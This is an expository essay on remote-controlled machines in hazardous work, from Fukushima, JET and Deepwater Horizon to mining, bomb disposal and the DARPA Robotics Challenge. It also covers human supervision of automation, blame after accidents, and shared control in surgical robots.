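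TEPCO has planned for the arm jamming or losing its cameras. Operators monitor the current in each motor for early signs of trouble, and they keep the arm straight when it has to stay inside so that it is easier to pull out. If the tip jams, they will cut it off and abandon the rest of the inspection. They have also tested bringing the arm back with no working cameras, using only the program and the virtual model. TEPCO expects to need some of these measures because the cameras cannot withstand the radiation dose planned for the whole job, and the smaller arms will have to replace the cameras during the work.

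In April, TEPCO (2026) hoped to start using the arm in the summer. It started on 2 October, after four postponements (*Yomiuri Shimbun*, 2026). The first three or four months are for cutting away rails and cables and mapping the interior. Removal of a few grams of debris should follow in early 2027. Large-scale removal will not start until the 2030s, and Particle News reports 2037 at the earliest.

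Radiation is high around both the pool and the debris, and TEPCO is doing both jobs by remote control. The main difference is that the fuel assemblies have a known shape, stand in known positions and were designed to be lifted by a crane, while nobody designed the debris. This strongly supports Minsky's view that machines work best when the plant suits them. It also qualifies his pessimism about old plants, since TEPCO could make the pool accessible by cutting a hole in a wall.

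### Building the site around the machine

Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had reached a similar conclusion long before. *A historical perspective of remote operations and robotics in nuclear facilities* (1992) reviewed 45 years of this work and found that repairs were usually not repetitive, structured or planned, so the equipment had to be flexible. Efficient work also depended on designing everything for remote handling, including the tools, the parts and the building. Minsky had presented versatile hands and suitable plants as parts of one programme, and the experience at Oak Ridge suggests that neither is much use without the other.

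Fusion makes the inside of the vessel radioactive at the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion machine at Culham in England, so its engineers planned for remote maintenance from the beginning. Wehe and colleagues wrote in 1989 that the work was difficult because the space was a ring with few entrances, lined with delicate tiles. JET used a long jointed boom carrying a pair of force-feedback arms called MASCOT. Stored programs moved the boom along rehearsed routes. An operator in a control room then controlled the arms and felt the bolts and tiles through them. In 1998, after experiments had left the vessel too radioactive for people to enter, operators used the system to replace a whole set of components at the bottom of the vessel.

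JET shut down at the end of 2023. RACE, the British centre that looks after its robots, is now adapting them to help dismantle the machine, according to Ingenia's *The robots hard at work in the UK’s most radioactive places*. Dismantling JET is harder for the robots than maintaining it, because its designers planned more for replacing parts than for cutting up the whole machine.

Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, is a better example of the vicious circle that Minsky complained about. One of its oldest buildings is a concrete silo from the early 1950s, which workers filled with radioactive metal from the top but which had no way to get the metal out. Engineers eventually cut openings high in the side, fitted them with shielded doors and reached in with a crane and a grab. They removed the first waste in 2023, about 70 years after the silo was built. A plant can be altered to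 suit remote machines, but at Sellafield this took much longer than including a door in the original design would have.

The United States has a similar problem with 273 large underground tanks of radioactive waste. People cannot work in them, so the government paid for a remotely controlled vehicle called Houdini. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Houdini II Remotely Operated Vehicle System* describes how engineers used the first version in the field and then built a second to fix its problems. In planned work, a team can learn from a disappointing robot and try again, which the teams at Chernobyl had no time to do.

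But even a well-designed site can become unpredictable. The steel arch slid over the Chernobyl ruin in 2016 contains two remotely operated cranes for dismantling the ruin, according to the IAEA's *Next generation tools enable faster more effective decommissioning of nuclear reactors*. In February 2025 a drone hit the arch, and inspectors later found that the arch could no longer contain radioactive material, according to SpaceWar. Minsky worried about unforeseen breakdowns of this kind.

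Machines had taken over routine jobs in working reactors much earlier. The thin tubes in a reactor's steam generators need regular inspection, and workers used to "jump" into the highly radioactive chamber at the end of the tubes to inspect them. Konstantinov and colleagues reported in 1985 that robots could now do the inspections and repairs. The tubes stay where the drawings show them, the job recurs at every shutdown, and, according to Wehe and colleagues, an idle reactor cost its owner about $1 million a day. These conditions favoured using robots, and few jobs at a damaged plant meet any of them.

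### The Deepwater Horizon blowout

On 20 April 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 people. The wellhead was about 1,500 m down, far too deep for divers, so remotely operated vehicles had to do all the work on the sea floor. These are machines with cameras, thrusters and mechanical arms that pilots on ships steer through a cable.

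The offshore industry had designed its equipment for these vehicles. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well about as tall as a five-storey building, had sockets where a vehicle could plug in a hose and pump fluid to force the valves shut. The pilots tried this for more than a week and failed. They first had to find and repair leaks in the hydraulic system. They also lost about a day pumping fluid into a socket that no longer worked the valve shown in their drawings, which had not been updated after the preventer was modified. Investigators later found that the drill pipe had buckled inside the preventer, so the blades meant to cut it and seal the well could not have closed properly however skilfully the pilots worked at the sockets.

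The pilots had more success with jobs that engineers on shore could plan and supply tools for. They watched the leak continuously, sprayed chemicals to disperse the oil, and helped to cut off the broken pipe and fit a cap that captured part of the flow. But in late June a vehicle bumped into the cap's venting system, and the crew had to take the cap off for several hours. In July the pilots unbolted a flange and helped to install a much tighter cap, which stopped the flow on 15 July, 87 days after the explosion.

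A fleet of capable remote hands was already at the site, but stopping the oil still took nearly three months. Most of that time was spent working out what had failed and building something to put over it. Minsky was right that remote hands had to be there, but he expected them to keep the cost of an accident low, and in this one a lack of hands was seldom the problem. The blowout also shows the limits of designing equipment for remote machines, because the sockets made for them were in place but the machinery behind the sockets had been changed.

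### Loaders and haul trucks

Underground metal mines use low, powerful loaders to scoop up broken rock, carry it along a tunnel and tip it down a shaft. Some of the rock lies in large caverns with unsupported roofs, where a rockfall could kill a driver. Mines first dealt with this by giving the operator a portable control box, so he could stand in the tunnel a short way behind the loader and watch it enter the cavern.

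This took the operator out from under the roof but put him on foot near a heavy machine. American coal mines had the same problem with continuous miners, machines that cut coal with a rotating drum. Remote control let operators leave the cab, but some then stood between the machine and the tunnel wall, where it could crush them when it swung round. More than 30 American miners have died in such accidents since the mid-1980s. In 2015 the US government began to require systems that stop the machine when a person is too close. Remote control protects operators only if they are away from the machine, so many mines have moved loader operators to a control room, sometimes on the surface.

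An operator in that room usually steers the loader for only part of the cycle. A computer drives it through the tunnel, guided by laser scanners. When it reaches the rock pile, the operator takes over and fills the bucket, because every pile is different and the wheels spin if the bucket goes in badly. Manufacturers are beginning to automate digging too, many years after driving.

On the surface, computers have almost completely taken over driving haul trucks at some large mines. Iron ore mines in Western Australia have run trucks with nobody aboard since 2008. Each truck follows a mapped road from the excavator to the dump and back, and stops if it detects an obstacle. The mine controls who may enter the area, and all other vehicles there carry equipment that reports their position. A person often still operates the excavator that loads the trucks.

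Accidents tend to happen where people and driverless trucks meet. In 2014, a driverless truck in Western Australia turned across the path of a water cart with a driver in it, and the two collided. In 2019, at another mine in the state, a driverless truck ran into a parked one at low speed, with nobody in either truck.

Counts of such incidents, like the FDA's reports on surgical robots, are hard to turn into rates. Driverless trucks work longer hours because they do not stop for meals or shift changes. Their computers also record every emergency brake, while a driver who nods off for a second and wakes up in time may tell nobody. A regulator could therefore easily receive more reports about driverless trucks even if they were safer.

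Driverless trucks can crash more often than trucks with drivers and still injure fewer people. Suppose trucks with drivers have eight collisions in a million hours, two of which injure one person each. Driverless trucks have ten in the same number of hours, but nine involve only empty machines, and the tenth injures one person in a pickup. That is a good reason to take the driver out of the truck, but having people steer the trucks from an office would also leave the cabs empty.

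A fair comparison would test remotely driven and driverless trucks on the same roads, but mines have had little reason to do this because paying somebody to steer each truck from an office saves little labour. Remotely driven loaders and driverless haul trucks do different work, so any difference in their accident rates would mostly reflect the different conditions in caverns and on haul roads.

### Bomb disposal

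In 1972 the British Army began using a small tracked robot called Wheelbarrow to deal with car bombs in Northern Ireland. Its operator drove it up to the bomb by cable and could then break the bomb apart with a jet of water. According to Brooks, the US military later used thousands of PackBots to deal with tens of thousands of roadside bombs in Afghanistan and Iraq.

The technician decides what the device probably is, how to approach it and when to fire, and only the robot is close enough to be destroyed if that judgement is wrong. Bombs are hard for a computer to handle because the person who built one may have meant to deceive whoever came to disarm it, so success against the last hundred does not guarantee much about the next. A technician in a heavy suit still has to walk up to any bomb that a robot cannot reach.

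### Where people still control the machine

Konstantinov and colleagues reported in 1985 that most experts expected practical autonomous robots in nuclear plants a decade or two after 2000. The experts were too optimistic about work at damaged reactors, but autonomous robots did come into use in mines, where conditions suited them.

| Work | Who controls the movement | What is known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
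| Exploring the basement at Three Mile Island | Operator | Very little |
| Lifting fuel from the pool at Fukushima | Operator | Shape, weight and position of each assembly |
| Moving the long arm into Unit 2 | Program, under an operator's supervision | The way in, but not all of the interior |
| Moving JET's boom | Program, under an operator's supervision | The whole route |
| Replacing parts inside JET | Operator | The design of each part |
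| Closing valves at Deepwater Horizon | Operator | The original drawings, some of them out of date |
| Filling a loader's bucket | Usually an operator | Roughly where the rock is |
| Driving a haul truck | Computer | The road, and where other vehicles are |
| Disarming a bomb | Operator | Very little |

Predictability explains much of this table. In 1989, Wehe and colleagues explained why by contrasting nuclear sites with factories. A factory can use clamps and fixtures to hold each part in the exact position the robot is programmed for, but a reactor building contains many objects that people can't fix in place. They thought that people were still better at interpreting a scene and making decisions with incomplete information, "although the gap is narrowing". Mine operators similarly made haul roads predictable by mapping them and keeping people out.

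The fuel pool and JET fit this pattern less well, since people kept direct control there although they knew nearly everything about the parts. One likely reason is the small number of repetitions. A haul truck makes the same trip thousands of times, which repays the cost of automating it, while the Unit 2 pool has only 615 assemblies to remove. A dropped fuel assembly could also stop the work for years, so a company has little to gain from saving a crane operator's wages.

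Whether the machine has to touch things also matters. At JET, at Fukushima and in the loader's tunnel, the computer controls travel, and a person takes over when the machine has to grip, bolt or dig. All three sites combine both forms of control on the same job, so none is predictable or unpredictable as a whole. Travel through a mapped space depends mostly on the machine's own movements, while contact depends on how the rock or bolt responds, which a map doesn't show. The steam generators are a partial exception, because robots there do touch the tubes, but the thousands of tubes are nearly identical.

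The table records what companies chose, but nobody tested an operator and a computer on the same rock pile or reactor bolt and counted the mistakes.

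## What human operators contribute and how they fail

Companies still put a person at the controls when remote work is unpredictable. They have good reasons, though fewer than it may seem. People operating a machine remotely also make mistakes they would not make with their own hands.

### What a person adds

A human operator can recognise and respond to a situation that nobody prepared for, such as an artery that did not show on the scan. A surgeon can also change the goal during an operation. If she sets out to remove a tumour and finds that the cancer has spread, she may decide to stop, while a machine instructed to remove the tumour would carry on. A medical board can also hold her to account by taking away her licence, which it cannot do to a computer.

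Unlike the other two reasons, accountability makes patients safer only if the prospect of blame makes someone more careful. Otherwise it matters after the harm, when the patient or family wants an answer.

A surgeon who supervises a computer instead of moving the robotic arm herself can still notice an artery, call off the operation and answer for the result, as long as she knows what is happening at the instrument's tip and has time to act. The argument for direct control rather than supervision therefore depends largely on whether moving the arm keeps a person better informed and readier to act.

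Operators can also notice a problem but misunderstand it. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the operators misread their instruments, concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off pumps that had started automatically. The automatic system would have done better without their intervention, but the control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level they were trying to judge.

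### Losing track of the remote scene

Cameras show only part of the remote scene. A camera with a 60-degree view covers a strip about 1.2 m wide at a distance of 1 m, so a robot's elbow can be jammed against a door frame without appearing in the picture. With a single camera, a gripper 5 cm short of a valve handle may seem to be touching it. Operators check for contact by looking for shadows or nudging the object to see if it moves. Both take time, and nudging can do damage.

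Operating a robot remotely is also tiring. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), ten novices drilled with a two-armed robot in a laboratory. They reported a much lower workload when a computer did part of the job than when they steered everything themselves through a virtual-reality headset.

Operators also make what engineers call mode errors, which happen when a control does different things at different times and the operator loses track of its current setting. A da Vinci surgeon uses the same hand controls for the camera and the instruments, and switches between them with a pedal. If she forgets which one she has selected, a correct hand movement moves the wrong thing. Endsley, who studies how automation affects people's awareness, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible mode error. The crew seem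 to have wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which the entry meant 3,300 feet a minute, which is about four times as steep at a typical approach speed.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, in California in June 2015, showed how operators cope with a bad connection. Twenty-three teams competed in the contest, which DARPA had set up after the robot failures at Fukushima. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross debris or rough ground, and climb stairs. The operators could see the course only through the robot's sensors.

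Once a robot went indoors, DARPA deliberately degraded the connection. One link was always on but carried only 9,600 bits a second. It could send the angles of 30 joints in a twentieth of a second, but a 50-kilobyte photograph would have taken about 42 seconds. A much faster link sent pictures in one-second bursts, with gaps of up to half a minute. Operators could not steer a walking robot joint by joint under those conditions.

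Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that the teams arrived at similar ways of dividing the work between operator and robot. An operator typically marked the valve or door handle in a picture or a three-dimensional scan. The computer refined the object's position, planned the movement and kept the robot balanced, and the operator could correct the planned footsteps. No team steered its robot entirely by hand or had it do a whole task without help. According to The Robot Report, the winning team, KAIST from South Korea, had written its software for low bandwidth, while the runner-up, IHMC, let the operator take more control when the robot seemed stuck.

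Atkeson's group, which had competed as WPI-CMU, asked the other teams to report what had gone wrong.

| Source of trouble | What the teams reported |
|---|---|
| Operators | Each of the top six teams made a major error that led to a fall, a reset or long delay, or a failed task |
| Software | Three teams had bugs that survived extensive testing, one of which contributed to a fall on the stairs |
| Hardware | WPI-CMU's robot ran for hours or at most days between faults, and its two forearms rarely worked at the same time |
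| Small differences from practice | A slightly longer drill bit caused one team problems, and another robot fell after misjudging the ground by 4 cm |
| Communication | Two teams lost contact in places where they expected a full connection, one of them for at least six minutes |

Atkeson and colleagues, who competed as WPI-CMU, found that operators made mistakes under time pressure even after months of practice. They found no sign that any robot fell because it was moving too fast. The team had entered the contest thinking that robots were the problem and came out thinking that operators were "the real issue", responsible for much of the good performance as well as many of the failures.

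The teams reported operators' mistakes, but nobody counted how often an operator saved a robot from its own, so this is not evidence that the robots would have done better alone. The top six were also the teams whose robots worked well enough for an operator's mistake to decide the result, whereas a robot that breaks down early gives its operator few chances to make one.

One remedy that did work was WPI-CMU's software, which estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings and froze the robot when it seemed about to push itself over. During the drilling task, this pause gave the operator time to rebalance the robot. The team finished both days without a fall or a reset, and Atkeson, Babu and colleagues credit much of this to automatic stopping and remote intervention in *No Falls, No Resets*. Tartan Rescue had no such protection when it lost contact with its robot while driving,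 and the robot crashed the car, although a program could easily have stopped it.

Boston Engineering (2022) advised teams to use fewer operators or give each a separate function, so that whoever is in control keeps track of the situation. Atkeson's group wanted operator interfaces with fewer options, and suggested that the best might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

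### The ironies of automation

The contest's operators had plenty to do, but once an operator becomes a supervisor, most of the job is watching. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why people do this badly. It deals mainly with chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are the hardest ones.

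Those parts also become harder, because manual skill fades without practice. An expert who has spent years watching a computer may be a novice again by the time it fails. Handling the failure probably requires unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than before.

Besides skill, an operator needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over from a computer in seconds must act without that knowledge. For a surgeon, the equivalent might be knowing that the tissue on the left has been tearing easily all morning.

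Experiments going back to the 1940s showed that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without taking them in.

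Even an attentive supervisor may not be able to judge what the computer is doing. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a robot is holding back a piece of tissue that is slowly giving way, and adjusts its grip to keep the tissue in position, the picture looks normal until the tissue tears.

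Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She thought the response to a failure that takes only seconds had to be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Her last irony was that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely get to practise. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that training, procedures and design can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

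Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Surgery could face the same problem. The first surgeons to supervise a robot that sews will have sewn thousands of wounds themselves, so a trial with them may be a poor guide to how supervisors without that experience would perform.

### Experiments on supervision

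In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which people made decisions about navigating a car with help from an expert system (a program that applies stored rules). The amount of help ranged over five levels, from none to full automation. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

Endsley and Kiris found that people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without help. Partial automation slowed people less. Under automation, people still picked up the basic facts of the situation but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought this was probably because people had stopped working through the problem and were only receiving answers.

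*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports a later experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task, with a computer taking different shares of monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. While the computer worked, people benefited most from having it carry out the actions, but after a failure, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. This supports keeping a surgeon's hands on the controls, although the task was far simpler than surgery.

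Linda Onnasch and her colleagues combined 18 such experiments in 2014. The original papers seldom reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each study by amount of automation and by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means more automation always went with more of the thing measured, and −1 means it always went with less.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average rank correlation |
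|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

People generally did better with more automation while it worked and worse once it failed. The correlations measure how consistent this pattern was but not how much performance changed, so a delay of half a second would count the same as one of half a minute.

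The pattern was stronger in the six studies that compared a computer that only analyses information with one that also chooses the action. In these studies, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. This boundary would matter in surgery, where it separates software that highlights a blood vessel from software that decides where to cut. However, the study-by-study results suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and both came from members of Onnasch's team. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than a correlation of −0.90 suggests.

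The experiment closest to remote manipulation is by Li, Wickens and colleagues, who had people control a simulated robotic arm in normal and abnormal conditions. Of the 18 studies in Onnasch's analysis, it showed the largest benefit in routine conditions, the largest drop in workload and the largest loss of awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems. They have a point, since 14 of the 18 studies used students. The trade-off was no weaker in the three studies with experts, but three are too few to settle the matter. Results from everyday supervision are also less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies of drivers supervising partly automated cars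 found an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in ordinary driving.

In tests of Chen's construction robot, the fully automatic program did best when everything was in its expected position. When the researchers disturbed the set-up by more than the program could correct, control shared with a person worked better. But the automatic runs had no supervisor, so the experiment does not show how many of the program's errors a supervisor would have caught.

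### How many errors a supervisor has to catch

Suppose that a surgeon controlling the arm directly makes 5 errors in every 1,000 steps that she does not correct in time. A computer doing the same steps makes 8, and she supervises it. The number of errors left is

*remaining errors = machine errors × (1 − share caught)*

If she catches 70% of the machine's errors, 2.4 remain, and the supervised machine is about twice as safe as direct control. If she catches 30%, 5.6 remain, and direct control is safer. The two are equally safe when she catches 37.5%.

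Bainbridge's argument suggests that the surgeon will catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer, because she has less reason to watch and less practice at stepping in. If the manufacturer improves the machine from 8 errors to 6, and her catch rate falls from 70% to 45%, 3.3 errors remain instead of 2.4, so the operation is more dangerous with the better machine. Her falling catch rate stops mattering once the machine is good enough. A machine that makes only 2 errors is safer than direct control even if she catches neither of them.

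Catching an error also means correcting it before it does harm. A surgeon who notices 80% of errors but corrects only half of those in time has a catch rate of 40%. She may also interrupt the machine when it was right, as the operators at Three Mile Island did, and any errors she causes reduce the benefit of supervision. In the 70% case, she would have to cause more than 2.6 errors per 1,000 steps to cancel that benefit.

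To settle a real case, researchers would need to measure:

- uncorrected errors under direct control and under the machine alone, on the same steps and with equally difficult patients;
- the share of the machine's errors that supervisors correct in time, late in a long session as well as at the start;
- new errors that supervisors cause by stepping in;
- how serious the remaining errors are, since a supervisor who catches every loose stitch but misses a cut artery has a high catch rate and a dead patient.

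For the first measurement, researchers would need about 11,000 steps under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of telling 5 errors per 1,000 from 8, and more in practice because one surgeon's steps tend to resemble each other. The catch rate is harder to measure because a machine that makes 8 errors per 1,000 steps takes 12,500 steps to produce 100 errors for the supervisor to catch. Researchers could plant errors in a simulator to speed this up, but Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a computer that fails too often. A supervisor who expects an error every few minutes will also catch more of them than one who has not seen any for a month.

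### Who takes the blame

A hospital or a company may keep a person in charge less to catch errors than to have someone to blame for accidents. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident they could not fully control, which protects the technology's reputation.

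Her main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over an aircraft that mostly flew itself. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. As the stall got worse, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

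Elish accepts that the pilots made fatal mistakes and that automation has made flying much safer overall. But she criticizes American news reports for concentrating on the pilots when their equipment, training and lack of practice had made them likely to fail. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

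The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is less clear-cut. A self-driving Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while that software was driving. The safety driver was looking down, and investigators later concluded that her phone had distracted her. They also faulted Uber for doing too little about the complacency that comes with automation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She deserved some of the blame, but Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why a company should not rely on a person monitoring an automated system to stay alert.

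Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

To have real control, a human controller needs the authority to stop the machine without asking anyone, the information to know when to stop it, and enough time to act. If a robot can cut an artery in a fifth of a second, a surgeon with her finger on the stop button cannot react in time to prevent it, and a hospital that names her as the safeguard only makes her the person to blame. To give her enough time, the machine would have to slow down near the artery, or stop by itself and wait for her, as WPI-CMU's robot did.

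The duties also need to be in writing before anything goes wrong. Bainbridge cited research showing that a person working with a computer must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, because otherwise the two have the same trouble as a human team with no clear division of responsibility. Chen's group wrote down an order of priority for its construction robot, with the emergency stop first, then limits on force and movement, then the operator, and finally the automatic program.

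With rules like these, investigators can work out who was in control at each moment if the machine records which command it followed. In Chen's arrangement, a force limit can overrule the operator. If a surgical robot worked the same way and the limit stopped a surgeon from pressing hard enough on a bleeding vessel, whoever set the limit would be responsible, even though the surgeon was at the controls.

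## How person and machine share control

A surgeon can get help from a computer without handing over the operation. Suppose she has to make a straight 40 mm cut with a blood vessel running 2 mm to its right. A computer with a map of the line and the vessel can resist her when she strays, steer the blade with her, or make the cut by itself once she has told it where to go.

### Limits on the surgeon's movement

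Rosenberg (1993) proposed giving remote operators virtual fixtures, which guide a tool as a ruler guides a pencil. A fixture exists only in the computer, but the operator feels resistance when the tool runs into it. In tests for the US Air Force, eight people wore an exoskeleton on their upper bodies and used a robot arm to put pegs into holes. They did better with virtual surfaces to lean on and sounds to guide them.

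Abbott, Marayong and Okamura's *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation* distinguishes virtual fixtures that guide a tool along a path from those that keep it out of a forbidden region. In surgery, the first kind would hold the blade near the planned line of the cut, and the second would keep it away from a blood vessel but let it move freely elsewhere.

At a console, the force-feedback motors can provide this resistance. In some other machines, the surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. A sensor measures how hard she pushes, and the robot moves the tool in response. A common rule for such a machine is

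*v = c[D + k(I − D)]f*

Here f is the surgeon's force and v is the tool's velocity. D keeps only the part of the force that points along the preferred direction, and I − D keeps the rest. The number c sets how fast the tool moves for each newton of force. The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the sideways force moves the tool, so a small k means strong resistance to sideways motion.

Suppose she pushes with 10 newtons, 30 degrees to the right of the line, and c is 0.5 mm a second per newton. Her push is 8.7 newtons along the line (10 × cos 30°) and 5 newtons across it (10 × sin 30°). With k = 0.1, the computer reduces the sideways part to 0.5 newtons. The blade moves at 4.3 mm a second along the line and 0.25 mm a second to the right, about 3 degrees off the line instead of 30.

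That is a large improvement, but a soft fixture like this slows an error without stopping it, so if she keeps pushing the same way, the blade will still reach the vessel about 35 mm into the cut. Designers can also tilt the preferred direction back towards the line whenever the blade has strayed, or make the fixture hard by setting k to zero. *Vision-assisted control for manipulation using virtual fixtures* describes both hard and soft versions on a robot that holds the tool along with its user.

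Under this control rule, zero force produces zero velocity, so the blade stops when the surgeon stops pushing. The computer can restrict her movements but can't start one itself.

### The Acrobot and the Mako

The Acrobot, developed at Imperial College London, applied this idea to cutting bone. The surgeon guided by hand a high-speed cutter mounted on a robotic arm, while the arm kept it within the planned cut. Engineers often call this kind of limit an "active constraint", and *Active Constraints/Virtual Fixtures* (Bowyer, Davies and Rodriguez y Baena, 2014) treats the term as another name for a virtual fixture.

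Cobb, Henckel and colleagues (2006), in *Hands-on robotic unicompartmental knee replacement*, tested the Acrobot in a randomised trial of partial knee replacement, an operation that resurfaces one side of the joint. The trial included 27 patients and 28 knees, 13 of which were operated on with the robot. The main measure was the angle between the thigh bone and the shin bone, measured from the front on a CT scan. All 13 knees in the robot group were within 2 degrees of the plan, compared with 6 of the 15 in the conventional group. The researchers saw no adverse effects from the robot, but operations with it took longer, by about 10 minutes according to *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty*.

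The evidence that patients were better off is weaker. Knee scores at six weeks and three months showed only a trend in favour of greater accuracy. *Seven year follow up of a PRCT* (Henckel, Alsop and colleagues, 2012), by the same research team, found a clearer difference seven years after surgery. Among 11 patients scored from each group, the robot group averaged 183 out of 200 on one knee score, against 138 for the conventional group. Three knees in the conventional group had already needed replacing because of pain, compared with none in the robot group.

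Leaving those three failures out of the scores makes the conventional group look better than it was, so their exclusion probably doesn't explain the gap between the groups. But the numbers are so small that, even if the robot made no difference, all three painful failures would fall in the conventional group about one time in seven. The published analysis also used a statistical test for matched pairs, although the patients were not paired, and the team included engineers who had worked on the robot.

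RACER-Knee, a much larger trial of a similar machine, came out in August 2026. It tested the Mako, made by the American company Stryker, in total knee replacement. The surgeon moves the saw, and the robot's arm holds it to the planned cut. Surgeons at ten British hospitals operated on 339 patients. The robot's tracking system needs pins in the shin, so patients in the conventional group got small matching cuts to keep them from knowing which operation they had received (Vaishya, 2026, *RACER-Knee Trial*).

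| RACER-Knee | Mako (168 patients) | Conventional (171 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from planned leg alignment | 2.0° | 2.8° |
| Joint score after 12 months (higher is better) | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 16 | 16 |

The joint score measures how far patients can forget that the knee is artificial. The researchers had looked for a difference of 12 points, and the confidence interval (7.5 points worse to 4.5 points better with the robot) rules that out. Pain and walking were also similar with and without the robot. According to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*, the robot added 10.5 minutes and about £950 to each operation. Stryker paid the extra costs of the robotic surgery but took no part in the analysis.

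The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Both found that the robot followed the plan more closely, but in RACER-Knee the conventional surgeons were already within 3 degrees on average, which left less to gain. Accurate implant placement may also matter more in partial knee replacement. A 2017 report on a trial of 139 patients, *Robotic arm-assisted versus conventional unicompartmental knee arthroplasty*, reported that the robot improved both implant accuracy and the way patients walked. The RACER-Knee team will follow its patients for ten years, so a difference in late failures could still appear.

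Another explanation, Vaishya suggests, is that surgeons don't know exactly which alignment is best for a given patient. A virtual fixture helps the surgeon carry out a plan but doesn't improve it.

### When the map is wrong

A fixture also depends on the computer tracking the positions of the tool and the tissue. Bone is well suited to this because it is rigid and a tracker pinned to it moves with it. Soft tissue stretches and slides, which is a large part of why active constraints have been used on patients mainly in bone surgery.

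In the example of the cut beside the vessel, suppose the computer sets a hard limit 1 mm to the right of the line, halfway to the vessel. If the tissue has shifted since the scan and the vessel is now only 0.5 mm from the line, the blade can cut the vessel without reaching the limit. The limit may even leave the surgeon worse off than having none, because she has learned to rely on it.

The opposite error is safer but can still harm the patient. If the vessel has moved away and a tumour extends past the limit, a hard fixture keeps the surgeon from removing all of it. With k = 0.1 she could push through, slowly. A designer who expects a poor map should therefore make the fixture soft, although a soft fixture gives less protection when the map is right.

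### Adding two commands together

In the second arrangement, the computer produces a steering command of its own, and the machine carries out a mixture of the two:

*u = (1 − a)u_human + a·u_robot*

The computer's share of the steering is a number, a, which ranges from 0, where the surgeon steers alone, to 1, where the computer does. During a cut, the computer might steer towards the cutting line while the surgeon sets the pace. Small wobbles of her hand then have less effect, and unlike a tremor filter, the computer can also correct slow drift.

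To choose its command, the computer has to guess what she is trying to do. Suppose she sees that the vessel has moved closer to the line and steers left to avoid it, at 4 mm a second. The software treats this as a slip and steers right, back to the line, at 6 mm a second. With a = 0.5, the blade moves

*0.5 × 4 left + 0.5 × 6 right = 1 mm a second to the right*

The surgeon is steering away from the vessel, but the blade is moving towards it. The blade would move in the wrong direction whenever the computer's share of control was above 0.4.

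Mixing the surgeon's commands with the computer's can go wrong even when both are sensible. If a small vessel crosses the line of the cut, and the surgeon steers left around it while the computer steers right at the same speed, an equal mixture sends the blade straight into the vessel.

Engineers often give the computer more control as its estimate of the operator's goal becomes more certain. This is reasonable if the estimate is based on the operator's hand movements. If it is based on the movement of the tool, which the computer is already helping to steer, the computer's own steering may make the estimate more certain.

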